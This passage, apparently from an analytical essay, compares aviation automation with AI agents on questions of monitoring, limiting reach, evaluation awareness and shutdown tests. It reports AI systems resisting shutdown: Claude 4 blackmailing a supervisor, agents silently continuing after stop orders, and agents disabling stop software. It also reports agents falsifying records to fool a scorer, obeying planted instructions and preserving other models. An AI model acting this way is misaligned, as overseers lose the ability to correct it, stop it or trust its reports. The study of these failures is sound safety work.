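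Interpretability can also help people look for a problem they suspect. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, using interpretability among other methods, while the team that could only converse with the model failed. This is encouraging, though the teams knew there was something to find and the researchers had put it there.

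These results narrow the gap between AI and flight software, mainly by helping developers explain past behaviour and check specific suspicions. They do not give a certifier reason to believe that a model will behave acceptably on untested inputs. Qantas 72 shows that readable code does not fully provide this assurance either. But Airbus could have checked the 1.2-second rule systematically, and nobody has an equivalent check for a large model's behaviour as a whole.

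An evaluator's access to a system matters as much as the techniques they use. Kierans and colleagues object that AI companies disclose little about how they test their systems, and that outside evaluators work under contract to test the finished product. An evaluator who can only talk to a model is in the same position as the team that failed.

### Machine-learned components in aircraft

Some aircraft components combine features of an autopilot and a language model. Engineers train a neural network for a narrow task, such as finding the runway in a camera image, and fix its weights before it enters service. They cannot read its reasoning as they would read ordinary code, but they can limit its outputs and check them with conventional software running alongside it.

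Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, consider which arrangements could make a neural network component safe enough. They doubt that a neural network working alone would be acceptable where safety requirements are more than minimal. Engineers have no broadly accepted way to calculate how often it will fail or to show that they have built it well enough.

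Alternatively, a simple monitor can check the network and disconnect it, or mark its output as invalid, when something looks wrong. Engineers can then develop the monitor to the strictest standard, Level A, and the network to a less demanding one, such as Level C. They don't need to understand everything the network does, only enough to recognise an unacceptable output.

A monitor can miss a network's errors if it checks only whether each command is within set limits. Suppose a network guides an aircraft down to a runway, and the monitor rejects any descent steeper than 3.5 degrees. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway, it may command a normal 3-degree descent to the taxiway, which the monitor would accept. To catch the error, the monitor would need another source of information, such as satellite navigation. Fenn and colleagues warn that adding such checks makes the monitor more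 complicated and harder to verify.

A monitor must also be able to fail differently from the system it checks. Each of the A330's main flight control computers had one channel that issued commands and another that monitored them. On Qantas 72, both channels used the same flawed rule for handling spikes in sensor data. The monitoring channel detected a discrepancy only after the nose had dropped, and only because it had read the sensors at slightly different times than the command channel.

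Disconnecting the network must also be safe, or something else must take over from it. Fenn and colleagues discuss adding a backup built to a stricter standard than the network. In the basic version of this design, the network has to detect its own failure and hand control to the backup, and they know of little evidence that such systems can do so reliably.

Regulators are moving cautiously. According to Kierans and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) AI Roadmap 2.0 bases certification on risk and requires that people can understand the AI and intervene. The FAA's roadmap treats AI as a tool, not an autonomous entity, and calls for a clear division between human and automated responsibilities. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for detailed specifications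 on AI trustworthiness. Kierans and colleagues doubt that present measures would be enough for a catastrophic AI failure.

Monitors could also work for AI agents when their outputs are narrow enough to check. A monitor can reject a descent angle that is too steep or a payment above a fixed sum, but there is no such simple test for a 2,000-line program or a page of advice. Checking those may require another AI system, which is also hard to inspect.

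### What the system can reach

Even a system that nobody understands can do only limited harm if it has few ways to act. An autopilot and autothrust can act only through the control surfaces and the engines. On the A300, pilots could override the autothrust by pressing lightly on the thrust levers. On the 737 MAX, MCAS could not restore power to the stabiliser's motor once the crew had used the cutout switches.

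People can still lose control of a system that has few actuators. The Qantas pilots were flying by hand when the nose dropped, because the autopilot had already disconnected. The flight computers could not disable a switch, but the pilots' sticks moved the elevator only through them. The captain pulled back promptly, but his stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch while the false angle persisted, for about 1.8 seconds in the first drop and 2.8 seconds in the second.

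Judging a system's reach by the size of each action can also be a mistake, because repeated actions add up, as the MCAS commands showed. A company might make the same mistake by letting an AI agent spend up to $100 at a time without limiting the number of purchases.

An agent with access to a computer may have ways to resist correction that no autopilot has. It may be able to write and run programs, message its supervisors, or disable the software meant to stop it, as the models in Hudson's experiments often did. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may give their most advanced systems wider permissions for internal work, where outside regulators cannot see them.

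| Possible means of resistance | Airliner's autopilot | AI agent with computer access | What the people deploying it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new software | None | Often part of its work | Where its programs run and what they can connect to |
| Persuading its overseer | None | Possible through any text the overseer reads | Whom it can contact, and who makes the decision to stop it |
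| Altering its own stop control | None | Possible if its permissions include that control | Keep the control on a separate system |
| Repeating small actions | Possible unless designers limit the total | Possible at high speed | Limit the total as well as each action |

Much of this difference comes from choices about deployment. The same model can answer questions in a chat window, with no other access, or run a company's servers with an administrator's password. The company can put the monitor on a separate machine that the model can't reach, give the model only temporary credentials, and keep a way to cut off its computing power that doesn't depend on the model, much as the cutout switches did not depend on MCAS.

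These restrictions make an agent less useful. An agent that maintains servers has to change settings, and one that cannot connect to the internet is of little use for research. A company that needs an agent for these jobs can limit its reach, but not as tightly as an autopilot's.

Deployment choices also cannot remove the influence of an agent's work. The agent's advice may persuade people who read it, and if someone runs its code on their own machine, the code has access that the agent never had. Aircraft designers can limit a stabiliser command to 2.5 degrees and still have a useful system, but nobody knows how to set a similar limit on what a report may lead its reader to do.

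Restrictions on an AI agent are also less durable than those on an autopilot. An autopilot cannot search for a way around its limits, so an adequate limit stays adequate unless a part fails or somebody changes the design. Restrictions on an AI agent are mostly software, which has flaws, so those that contain one model may not contain a successor that is better at finding the flaws.

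## Whether a safe record predicts the behaviour of a more capable system

Developers need to judge how a more capable AI system will behave before they rely on it. They could point out that autopilots have disconnected on command for decades and that earlier AI models have often behaved well in tests. Both records describe other systems, so their value as evidence depends on why those systems behaved as they did.

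### When an analogy counts as evidence

An argument by analogy uses a familiar source to draw a conclusion about a less familiar target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains the usual terms, which come from the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The features that source and target share are the positive analogy, and the known differences are the negative analogy. The arguer then infers that the target also has some further feature of the source.

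Optimists would like to infer that an advanced AI agent, like an autopilot, will leave its off switch alone. The two systems are similar in that both act on a person's behalf, both can work against what that person wants at the moment, and both come with a way to stop them. They differ in that the agent may predict what its overseer will do, it has more ways to act, and nobody wrote out its rules.

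Counting the similarities and differences between cockpit automation and advanced AI won't settle whether the safe record of one can predict the behaviour of the other. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

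In an argument by analogy, Hesse required the shared features to be causally related to the inferred one in the source. She also required that the known differences include nothing essential to the source. Physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid, and Hesse thought the analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat is not conserved. Her causal condition is probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve features that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal would attract lightning too, although he knew of no causal link between those features and attraction to points.

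According to the philosopher Paul Bartha, an argument by analogy needs a clear connection in the source between the shared features and the inferred one, such as a cause or a mathematical proof. It also needs a reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A difference between the source and the target matters only if it breaks that connection.

An autopilot does not interfere with its disconnect button because it makes no predictions. Since a planner can predict what would happen if somebody pressed the button, the two systems differ in the feature that produces the autopilot's good behaviour, and the analogy fails however many other features they share.

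The same difference does not weaken an analogy between institutions. Managers, costs and the absence of a deadline help explain why China Airlines delayed modifying its A300s. An AI company also has managers and costs, and may also have no deadline, whether or not its product can plan.

### What the autopilot record does to the odds

Bayes' theorem gives a way to measure how much an observation should change somebody's mind:

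odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Two rival hypotheses, that advanced agents will accept correction and that they will resist it, each start with a probability of 0.5. The observation is that no autopilot has ever tried to defeat its disconnect switch. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

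Autopilots do not represent their off switch, so we would almost certainly see them leave it alone whether or not advanced agents will accept being switched off. The likelihood ratio is about 1, so a starting probability of 0.5 that advanced agents will accept stays at 0.5. Even with probabilities for the observation of 0.999 if they will accept and 0.998 if they will not, it would rise only to 0.5003. More flights would not help, since each also has a ratio of about 1.

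Autopilots disconnect reliably, which supports the claim that engineers are good at building stop controls. That skill may not be enough to make AI controllable, because an AI agent might try to keep people from using even a well-built switch.

Pessimists can make the same mistake with Nagoya and the 737 MAX crashes. Those accidents followed from rules that designers had written, and would have been just as likely whether advanced AI turns out to be docile or to resist correction for strategic reasons. Their likelihood ratio as evidence of strategic resistance is therefore also about 1.

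It is also possible to count the accidents twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the facts in an analogy are usually already known, so they cannot raise a probability that already reflects them. Someone who considered Nagoya when settling on 0.5 should not revise that number when reminded of the accident. One proposed solution is to use analogies earlier, to show that a new hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. Nagoya and MCAS can show this for the hypothesis that an AI agent will obstruct its operator by accident.

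Aviation provides more direct evidence about whether people install, maintain and use overrides. Suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that companies usually install optional safety fixes promptly and that they usually wait until somebody compels them. If a delay like China Airlines' has a probability of 0.2 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second, it is three times as likely under the second, and observing it raises the second hypothesis's probability from 0.5 to 0.75.

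These figures are only illustrative, and the real ratio is probably smaller. Investigators examined the delay because the aircraft had crashed, and would have had little reason to write about an airline that installed the modification in the first month. A fair estimate would need the record of every airline that received the bulletin. Evidence about the use of overrides has the same weakness. A Lion Air crew stopped MCAS with the cutout switches, but people know about it mainly because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight.

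### How long a clean record has to be

A record with no failures can be used to put an upper bound on the risk of failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple rule for surgeons. If a particular disaster has not happened in *n* operations, the 95 per cent upper bound on its risk is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is more than 30. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out, at that level of confidence, a death rate above about 3 per cent.

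The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability *p*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Airliners have a much harder target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, although the requirement formally excluded software faults. They did not think the figure unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Demonstrating that rate from a clean record alone would take three billion hours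 without a failure, or 1,000 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

Testing on the ground is no quicker. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Ten copies of the system running continuously would take an average of 114,155 years to produce the first failure. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, but testers could rarely afford more than ten.

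Confidence in flight software therefore has to come largely from other evidence, such as the design process and experience with similar products. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how little a short record adds for somebody with no prior opinion. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. They also warned that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another, and that nobody has a measure of how similar two software products are. They asked, for instance, how similar building an automatic landing system is to building a fly-by-wire system.

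AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a model through a million tests cheaply. Similarly, for conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that other doubts then mattered more, such as whether the testing equipment was trustworthy. With AI agents, much of the doubt is whether the tests resemble the situations that matter.

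The 3/*n* rule assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure. Suppose an agent never resists shutdown when it recognises a test, but resists one in every hundred requests when it believes nobody is watching. A million clean tests would give an upper bound of three in a million on its failure rate. That bound would be correct for tests, but the agent's failure rate when it believes nobody is watching would be more than 3,000 times higher.

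New opportunities cause a similar problem. Suppose a company has asked its agents to stop 10,000 times and they always have, but the agent had enough access to block the request in only 60 of those cases. For an agent that resists only when it can succeed, the relevant *n* is 60 and the bound is 5 per cent, not 0.03 per cent. For a successor with a kind of access that no earlier agent had, *n* is zero and the rule gives no bound.

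Aircraft can also meet conditions that their safety record does not cover, as Qantas Flight 72 did. But the data spikes that caused its sudden drop did not depend on whether anyone was monitoring the aircraft, so the fault appeared in ordinary flying at its natural rate. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish rare inputs that make an AI misbehave from an AI that is deliberately waiting for a good opportunity to do so. More ordinary testing will eventually find the rare inputs, but it may never expose an AI that behaves well until that opportunity comes.

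Developers can avoid long tests by combining two modest records only if the failures are independent. If an agent resists once in 1,000 tasks and a separate monitor misses one violation in 1,000, independence would imply one undetected violation in a million tasks. Butler and Finelli recount an experiment in which researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicted. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. A strategic agent could also choose to resist when it expected the monitor to miss the violation, and the undetected rate could then be as high as one in 1,000.

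### What a passed test proves about an agent

Unlike the autopilot record, a test of the agent itself can help show whether it accepts or resists correction, because the two kinds of agent may behave differently in the test. Suppose a developer tells an agent to stop in the middle of a task. An agent that accepts correction complies with probability 0.95, since it sometimes misunderstands, while one that resists complies with probability 0.5.

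If the agent complies, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, and the probability that it accepts correction rises from 0.5 to about 0.66. Ten such results in a row, if they are independent, raise that probability to 0.998.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can remove most of a compliant result's value as evidence. If resisting agents recognise the test and comply 90 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio falls to 0.95/0.9, or about 1.06. One compliant result then raises a probability of 0.5 to only about 0.51, and ten independent compliant results raise it to about 0.63.

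Ten results may be even weaker evidence than that, because an agent that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. Suppose 80 per cent of resisting agents recognise the test every time and behave as accepting agents would, while the other 20 per cent comply half the time. Repeating the test would soon expose the 20 per cent but none of the rest.

| Resisting agents in the test | Probability of acceptance after one compliant result | After ten |
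|---|---|---|
| Comply half the time | 0.66 | 0.998 |
| Comply 90% of the time, independently in each test | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 80% always recognise the test and pass as accepting agents; 20% comply half the time | 0.52 | 0.56 |

In the last case, the probability stays at about 0.56 even after a million compliant results. To raise it further, the developer needs a different test that fewer resisting agents recognise.

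Evaluation awareness weakens a test only when it changes the behaviour of agents that would otherwise resist correction. Developers therefore need to know how agents that believe a situation is real behave differently from agents that believe it is staged.

A failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. If resisting agents comply half the time, one refusal lowers the probability that an agent accepts correction from 0.5 to 0.09. If they recognise tests and so comply 90 per cent of the time, refusals are rarer, but a single refusal still lowers the probability to 0.33.

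### From safe to dangerous situations

In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks the hardest part of the task is that developers cannot directly test the case they care about most. He calls a situation dangerous if the AI has a real chance of escaping human control in it, and safe otherwise. Developers can train and test only in safe situations, but they need good behaviour to carry over to the dangerous ones. If it does not, they may be unable to retrain the system and try again. Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

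Carlsmith does not regard the problem as hopeless. People often predict behaviour in situations they have never tested. In a talk (Carlsmith, 2025), he gives the example of his friend Bob, who has never had the chance to shoot him. Carlsmith would trust Bob with a gun because of what he knows about Bob and about people in general. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt, after many tests of parts of the mission.

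Other difficulties make AI harder to predict than Bob. Developers may be unable to tell whether an agent's work is good, or to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it. They cannot test situations that depend on technology nobody has invented, and they understand little of the agent's internal reasoning. Carlsmith thinks the worst difficulty is that the agent, unlike a nuclear plant, may deliberately work against the tests.

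A member of the audience objected that people have long lived alongside things they do not fully control, including viruses, which adapt well. Carlsmith answered that the virus behind COVID did not think about what vaccine researchers were doing or try to infiltrate their laboratories. The trim law differs from the planner in the same way, so a long history of living with viruses or machines may be weak evidence of how capable agents would behave.

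An honest agent could also fail in a new situation. Carlsmith imagines an agent that objects to breaking physical locks but not electronic ones, and that has never stolen anything because stealing always meant breaking a physical lock. The agent hid nothing from its testers, who had never presented it with an electronic lock.

Developers can move towards dangerous situations in smaller steps by changing one thing at a time. Carlsmith advises them to increase an agent's capabilities while its options are still restricted, study it thoroughly, and only then give it more access. If capability and access increase together, the old record comes from a less capable agent in a more restricted situation. But the more capable an agent is, the fewer situations are safe to test it in, and a very persuasive one might be dangerous even to talk to.

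An AI has to be safe only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every conceivable one. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that even an AI with alien motivations could follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers can also study an AI far more intensively than a person, by running it through huge numbers of situations and seeing how changes in training alter its behaviour.

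### Whether gradual deployment gives enough warning

Those who, like Decker, favour fixing AI problems as they appear can reply that developers can extend an agent's access in stages, so that an agent that resists correction may reveal itself while it is still weak. Bishop, a software-safety researcher, makes a related argument about conventional systems such as avionics. Testing before use cannot show that critical software is safe enough, Bishop argues, but engineers can justify stronger claims if they also count external protections against accidents and the correction of faults found in service.

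A clean record is some evidence that an agent accepts correction, because an agent that resists it might give itself away. Suppose a developer extends an agent's access in five stages, and at each stage a resisting agent has a 20 per cent chance of being caught because it misjudges an opportunity or hides the evidence badly. Its chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If an accepting agent always gets through, a clean record raises the probability that the agent is accepting from 0.5 to 0.75. Catching an agent resisting would be even more useful, because the developer could study a real attempt in detail. Carlsmith lists catching such behaviour in the wild as one way to deal with agents that fake good behaviour.

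The result depends on that 20 per cent. If the agent waits until it can succeed, like the captive in Alexander's story, its chance of exposure in the early stages is zero and its clean record has a likelihood ratio of 1. More capable agents will probably judge their chances better, so developers who got a warning from one generation may not get one from the next. But many agents will be impatient or overconfident, and a single clumsy attempt may be enough to warn a developer.

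Even after a developer succeeds in one dangerous situation, others will follow. Carlsmith accepts that the first success would be meaningful evidence that the developer's methods work. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for the chance that a development method that has succeeded *n* times out of *n* will succeed next time. For somebody who started with no opinion, the chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is two in three after one success and 11 in 12 after ten. The formula treats every attempt as equally difficult, so its estimates are optimistic when each new agent is more capable than the last.

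Fixing an agent after a failure also changes what we can infer from its later record. A software repair can introduce a new fault, as Airbus's repair of the A330's software did, so engineers need a fresh period without failures before they can trust the repair. Retraining an agent may remove its tendency to resist correction, or it may teach the agent to recognise the kind of test it failed. In either case the agent would pass that test. To find out which happened, a developer has to use tests that were kept out of training.

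## How present AI agents respond when told to stop

Researchers can interrupt an AI agent in the middle of a task to test directly whether it stops when told to. In the tests so far, most agents have stopped most of the time. The exceptions depended on the model, the task and the wording of the request, and many of them are better explained by the agent trying to finish its task than by a wish to survive.

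### Interrupting recorded work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for turning any recording of an agent's work into a shutdown test. Thornley, whose theorems imply that many agents have a reason to resist shutdown, is a co-author. The researchers take the record of a task, including the agent's replies and the results of its commands, and cut it off partway through. They add a stop request and give the record to the model they are testing, which has to respond as if the work were its own. A controller program blocks any task commands the model then issues.

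The study used 50 tasks from each of three sets. In SWE-bench Verified, agents fix bugs in real software projects. In Terminal-Bench 2, they carry out tasks by typing commands into a text-only terminal. SWE-chat contains sessions that developers recorded while working with a coding agent.

The plainest of the six stop requests just told the agent to stop working on the task. The others gave a source or a reason: an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure elsewhere that needed the agent's computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task, and a token budget that was 95 per cent used. The seven models were Anthropic's Fable 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, Grok 4.6 and three Chinese models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B). Each model received all six requests at ten points in each of 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests.

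An agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop, because attackers hide false instructions in the files and web pages that agents read. Unlike the autopilot of Aeroflot 593, which could not detect who was turning the wheel, Biyani and colleagues' agents could check who sent a request. Each shutdown request carried a cryptographic signature, and the agent could have the controller program check it against the operator's key. The agent could then stop, postpone the shutdown or refuse it. The researchers counted an agent as non-compliant if it postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task.

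### How often agents carried on

Agents failed to comply when told to stop in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Three models accounted for most of these failures. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen reached 11.7 per cent, DeepSeek 8.5 and Kimi 3.9, while the other four models stayed at or below 1.1 per cent on every set. Qwen's rate was 13 times higher on Terminal-Bench than on SWE-bench, so good results on one kind of work may not carry over to another. The sets also differed in how the request arrived and how the researchers scored the replies, which may explain part of the gap.

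These figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor carried on, such as empty or garbled ones, which also matter to anyone who urgently needs an agent to stop. On Terminal-Bench, agents registered a stop in 90.3 per cent of tests, so nearly one request in ten failed.

Fable 5 was never non-compliant in its 3,000 tests on Terminal-Bench. If those tests were independent, the 3/*n* rule would put its true rate of non-compliance below about 0.1 per cent. But the tests came from only 50 tasks, and if an agent's response depends mainly on the task, *n* is closer to 50 and the bound is closer to 6 per cent.

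When agents did not comply with an instruction to stop, only 17 per cent of their replies on SWE-bench and 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench said they were postponing or refusing. In most of the other replies, the agents continued the task without announcing it. A company that monitored its agents only for refusals would miss most of this behaviour.

A separate AI model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agent gave, as percentages of those replies in each set:

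| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but registers a postponement | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| Treats the request as a deadline | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Other | 7.8 | 9.3 | 17.1 |

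An agent's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its own arithmetic showed. Still, some replies are informative. Kimi took a budget warning that ordered it to stop as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In another test, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine and then postponed it because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. A human colleague might also ask for a little more time, but an overseer stopping the agent because the repair was dangerous would not want to grant it.

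Suspicion was the most common reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, mainly because of Qwen, which seldom used the signature check when it expressed suspicion. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of non-compliant replies came even after the controller had confirmed the signature.

Some of the non-compliance was probably accidental. Qwen failed to comply with 18 per cent of the plain stop requests on SWE-chat, its worst result on that set. In nearly half of all the non-compliant replies to that request, almost all of them Qwen's, the model accepted the order but registered the wrong command.

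On all three sets, agents failed to comply least often when the task was cancelled. This fits the idea that agents carry on to finish the task, since a cancelled task is no longer worth finishing. The evidence is only weak, because the six requests differed in several ways at once.

### Requests that an agent cannot verify

Biyani and colleagues first ran the same six requests as plain text, without the signature check or a trusted operator, and interrupted at only one point for each task and request. On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate was 47.5 per cent for Qwen, 29.1 per cent for Kimi and 23 per cent for Fable 5, whose rate was zero with the check.

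Fable 5's rise from zero to 23 per cent overstates the change. The main results left out empty and garbled replies, but without the check the researchers counted these as non-compliant, along with every other reply that did not register a stop. For a fairer comparison, the table gives the share of all Terminal-Bench replies that did not register a stop. It also gives the results of a further test in which stopping was the wrong response.

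| Model | Non-compliant, with check | Did not stop, with check | Did not stop, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
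| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

By this measure, Fable 5 still did much worse without the check, with its failure rate rising from 6.1 to 23 per cent. DeepSeek did much better without the check, perhaps because the extra instructions confused it. About half of Fable 5's failures came from the budget warning, which it failed to obey 70 per cent of the time.

Shutdown resistance means continuing after an authorised request. It is hard to call these failures shutdown resistance because the agent had no proof that anyone with authority had sent the message, and ignoring unexplained commands in a terminal is often the right thing to do.

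In a further test, the researchers planted the human overseer's emergency halt in data the agent read during its task, such as a spreadsheet or a code file. An agent should treat such text as data and keep working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, while Fable 5 stopped in one and Qwen in none. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents face a trade-off when they cannot verify the sender, because the models that best obey genuine requests are also the most likely to obey planted ones.

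The trade-off looks weaker when the wording is the same. The planted message used only the emergency halt, whereas the rates for genuine requests average all six wordings. When the emergency halt appeared openly in the terminal without a signature, Fable 5 obeyed it 96 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek and Kimi always did. Each of the three obeyed the planted version in at most five of 32 cases, so they, unlike Gemini, could mostly tell the two apart without a signature. The samples are small, with 50 open requests and 32 planted ones per model.

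A signature check helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6-Sol almost always stopped when told to, but it checked the signature in only 7 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests. Nobody tested planted requests with the check available, but an agent that stops without checking would presumably stop for a forged request too.

### When stopping would leave the task unfinished

Thorstad reviews an earlier experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that requesting the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and the older Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

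Instructions made a large difference. Telling the models to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the prompt added that the models should comply even if doing so interfered with their current task. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt put shutdown above every other instruction.

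Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, suspected that the models were unsure which of two instructions took priority. They built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a stricter standard that counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs. A warning that it should allow a shutdown raised this to 84 per cent. When the prompt also said that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied when the researchers told it that they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. The clearer prompts had the same effect on o3 and o4-mini.

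They also removed the conflict by asking for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time. A system that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it, so this result is evidence against survival as the main motive. It does not rule out a weak preference for survival that the instructions outweighed. The test also did not include Grok 4, the model that had resisted most persistently.

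Researchers on both sides now largely agree that the models were trying to finish the task, but they disagree about how reassuring that is. Some think that if a sentence in the prompt can make stopping the priority, developers have an easy and effective remedy, at least while models get their goals from instructions. Others reply that the theory of shutdown resistance requires only a goal that is harder to achieve after being switched off, not a survival instinct. They argue that the prompt suppresses one result of the model's reasoning without changing the reasoning itself, and that nobody can list in advance every other unwanted action it might lead to.

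The prompts in *ShutdownMod* included instructions on how to stop, but they also listed postponing and refusing as options and did not state that stopping took priority over the task. Stating that priority might reduce or eliminate the remaining non-compliance.

Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he gives four reasons not to infer that future systems would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe:

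- No model in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment was about to cause any significant harm.
- It was a single study of a single task.
- The resistance that survived clear instructions was largely confined to Grok 4, and the results for the other 12 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.
- Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearer instructions removed the effect in the models they tested.

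The complaint about a single task is weaker now that *ShutdownMod* has found non-compliance in three sets of tasks, though at much lower rates. The point about Grok 4 is stronger, because Grok 4.6 was among the most compliant models in *ShutdownMod*, but the two tests differ too much to show that its developers fixed the problem. The absence of serious harm is still the best reason for caution in interpreting these results, and it applies to *ShutdownMod* as well, since its agents were doing ordinary programming. For the same reason, compliance in these tests does not show that an agent would stop when much more was at stake.

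### Controllers, strategic agents or something between

An agent that receives a stop request and issues its next command without acknowledging the request behaves rather like the trim law. But the trim law registered only height, whereas AI agents read the request, sometimes check who sent it, and respond differently when its wording changes. They therefore have some representation of the overseer, which they use mostly to decide whether a request is genuine or outranks the task.

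The models in Schlatter and colleagues' experiment were more like the planner with the stop button. A message told them that their next step would trigger a shutdown, and they acted to avoid it. But they only had to predict the behavior of a script that the message had described, which is much easier than predicting when a person will intervene.

Incidents outside shutdown tests are similarly mixed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack coordinated without permission and falsified some of their records while trying to mislead an automated scorer, but rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, with minimal real-world impact.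 According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic attributes most of these actions to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task as given.

An agent that falsifies a record because a scorer may read it is behaving strategically, since it is acting on a prediction of how its evaluator will respond. The agents at Hugging Face did this to pass a test, not to stay switched on. Their case suggests that persistence and strategy can occur together. A system can pursue an ordinary task by predicting and misleading anyone who might obstruct it, including an overseer who wants to stop it. METR's finding that deception of people was rare is tentative, because METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and considered these readers often unreliable.

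Unfinished work does not explain all resistance to shutdown. Thorstad also recounts a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The threat was plainly strategic, because it could work only by changing the supervisor's decision. In one version, most models still resorted to blackmail even though they had no assigned goal and the emails said their replacement would share their aims. Anthropic's researchers could not tell how much of this behaviour came from a drive to survive, bad reasoning about what the company needed, or suspicion of the set-up. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in the original blackmail tests.

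Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The goal of finishing a task does not obviously explain this behavior either. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating human loyalty or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

On this evidence, present agents fall between the two types. Most comply when told to stop, and those that do not usually seem to be continuing the task, as a controller would. But in other settings, some of the same kinds of system have predicted and manipulated an evaluator or supervisor, so it would be a mistake to infer from the low rates in *ShutdownMod* that these agents are incapable of strategy.

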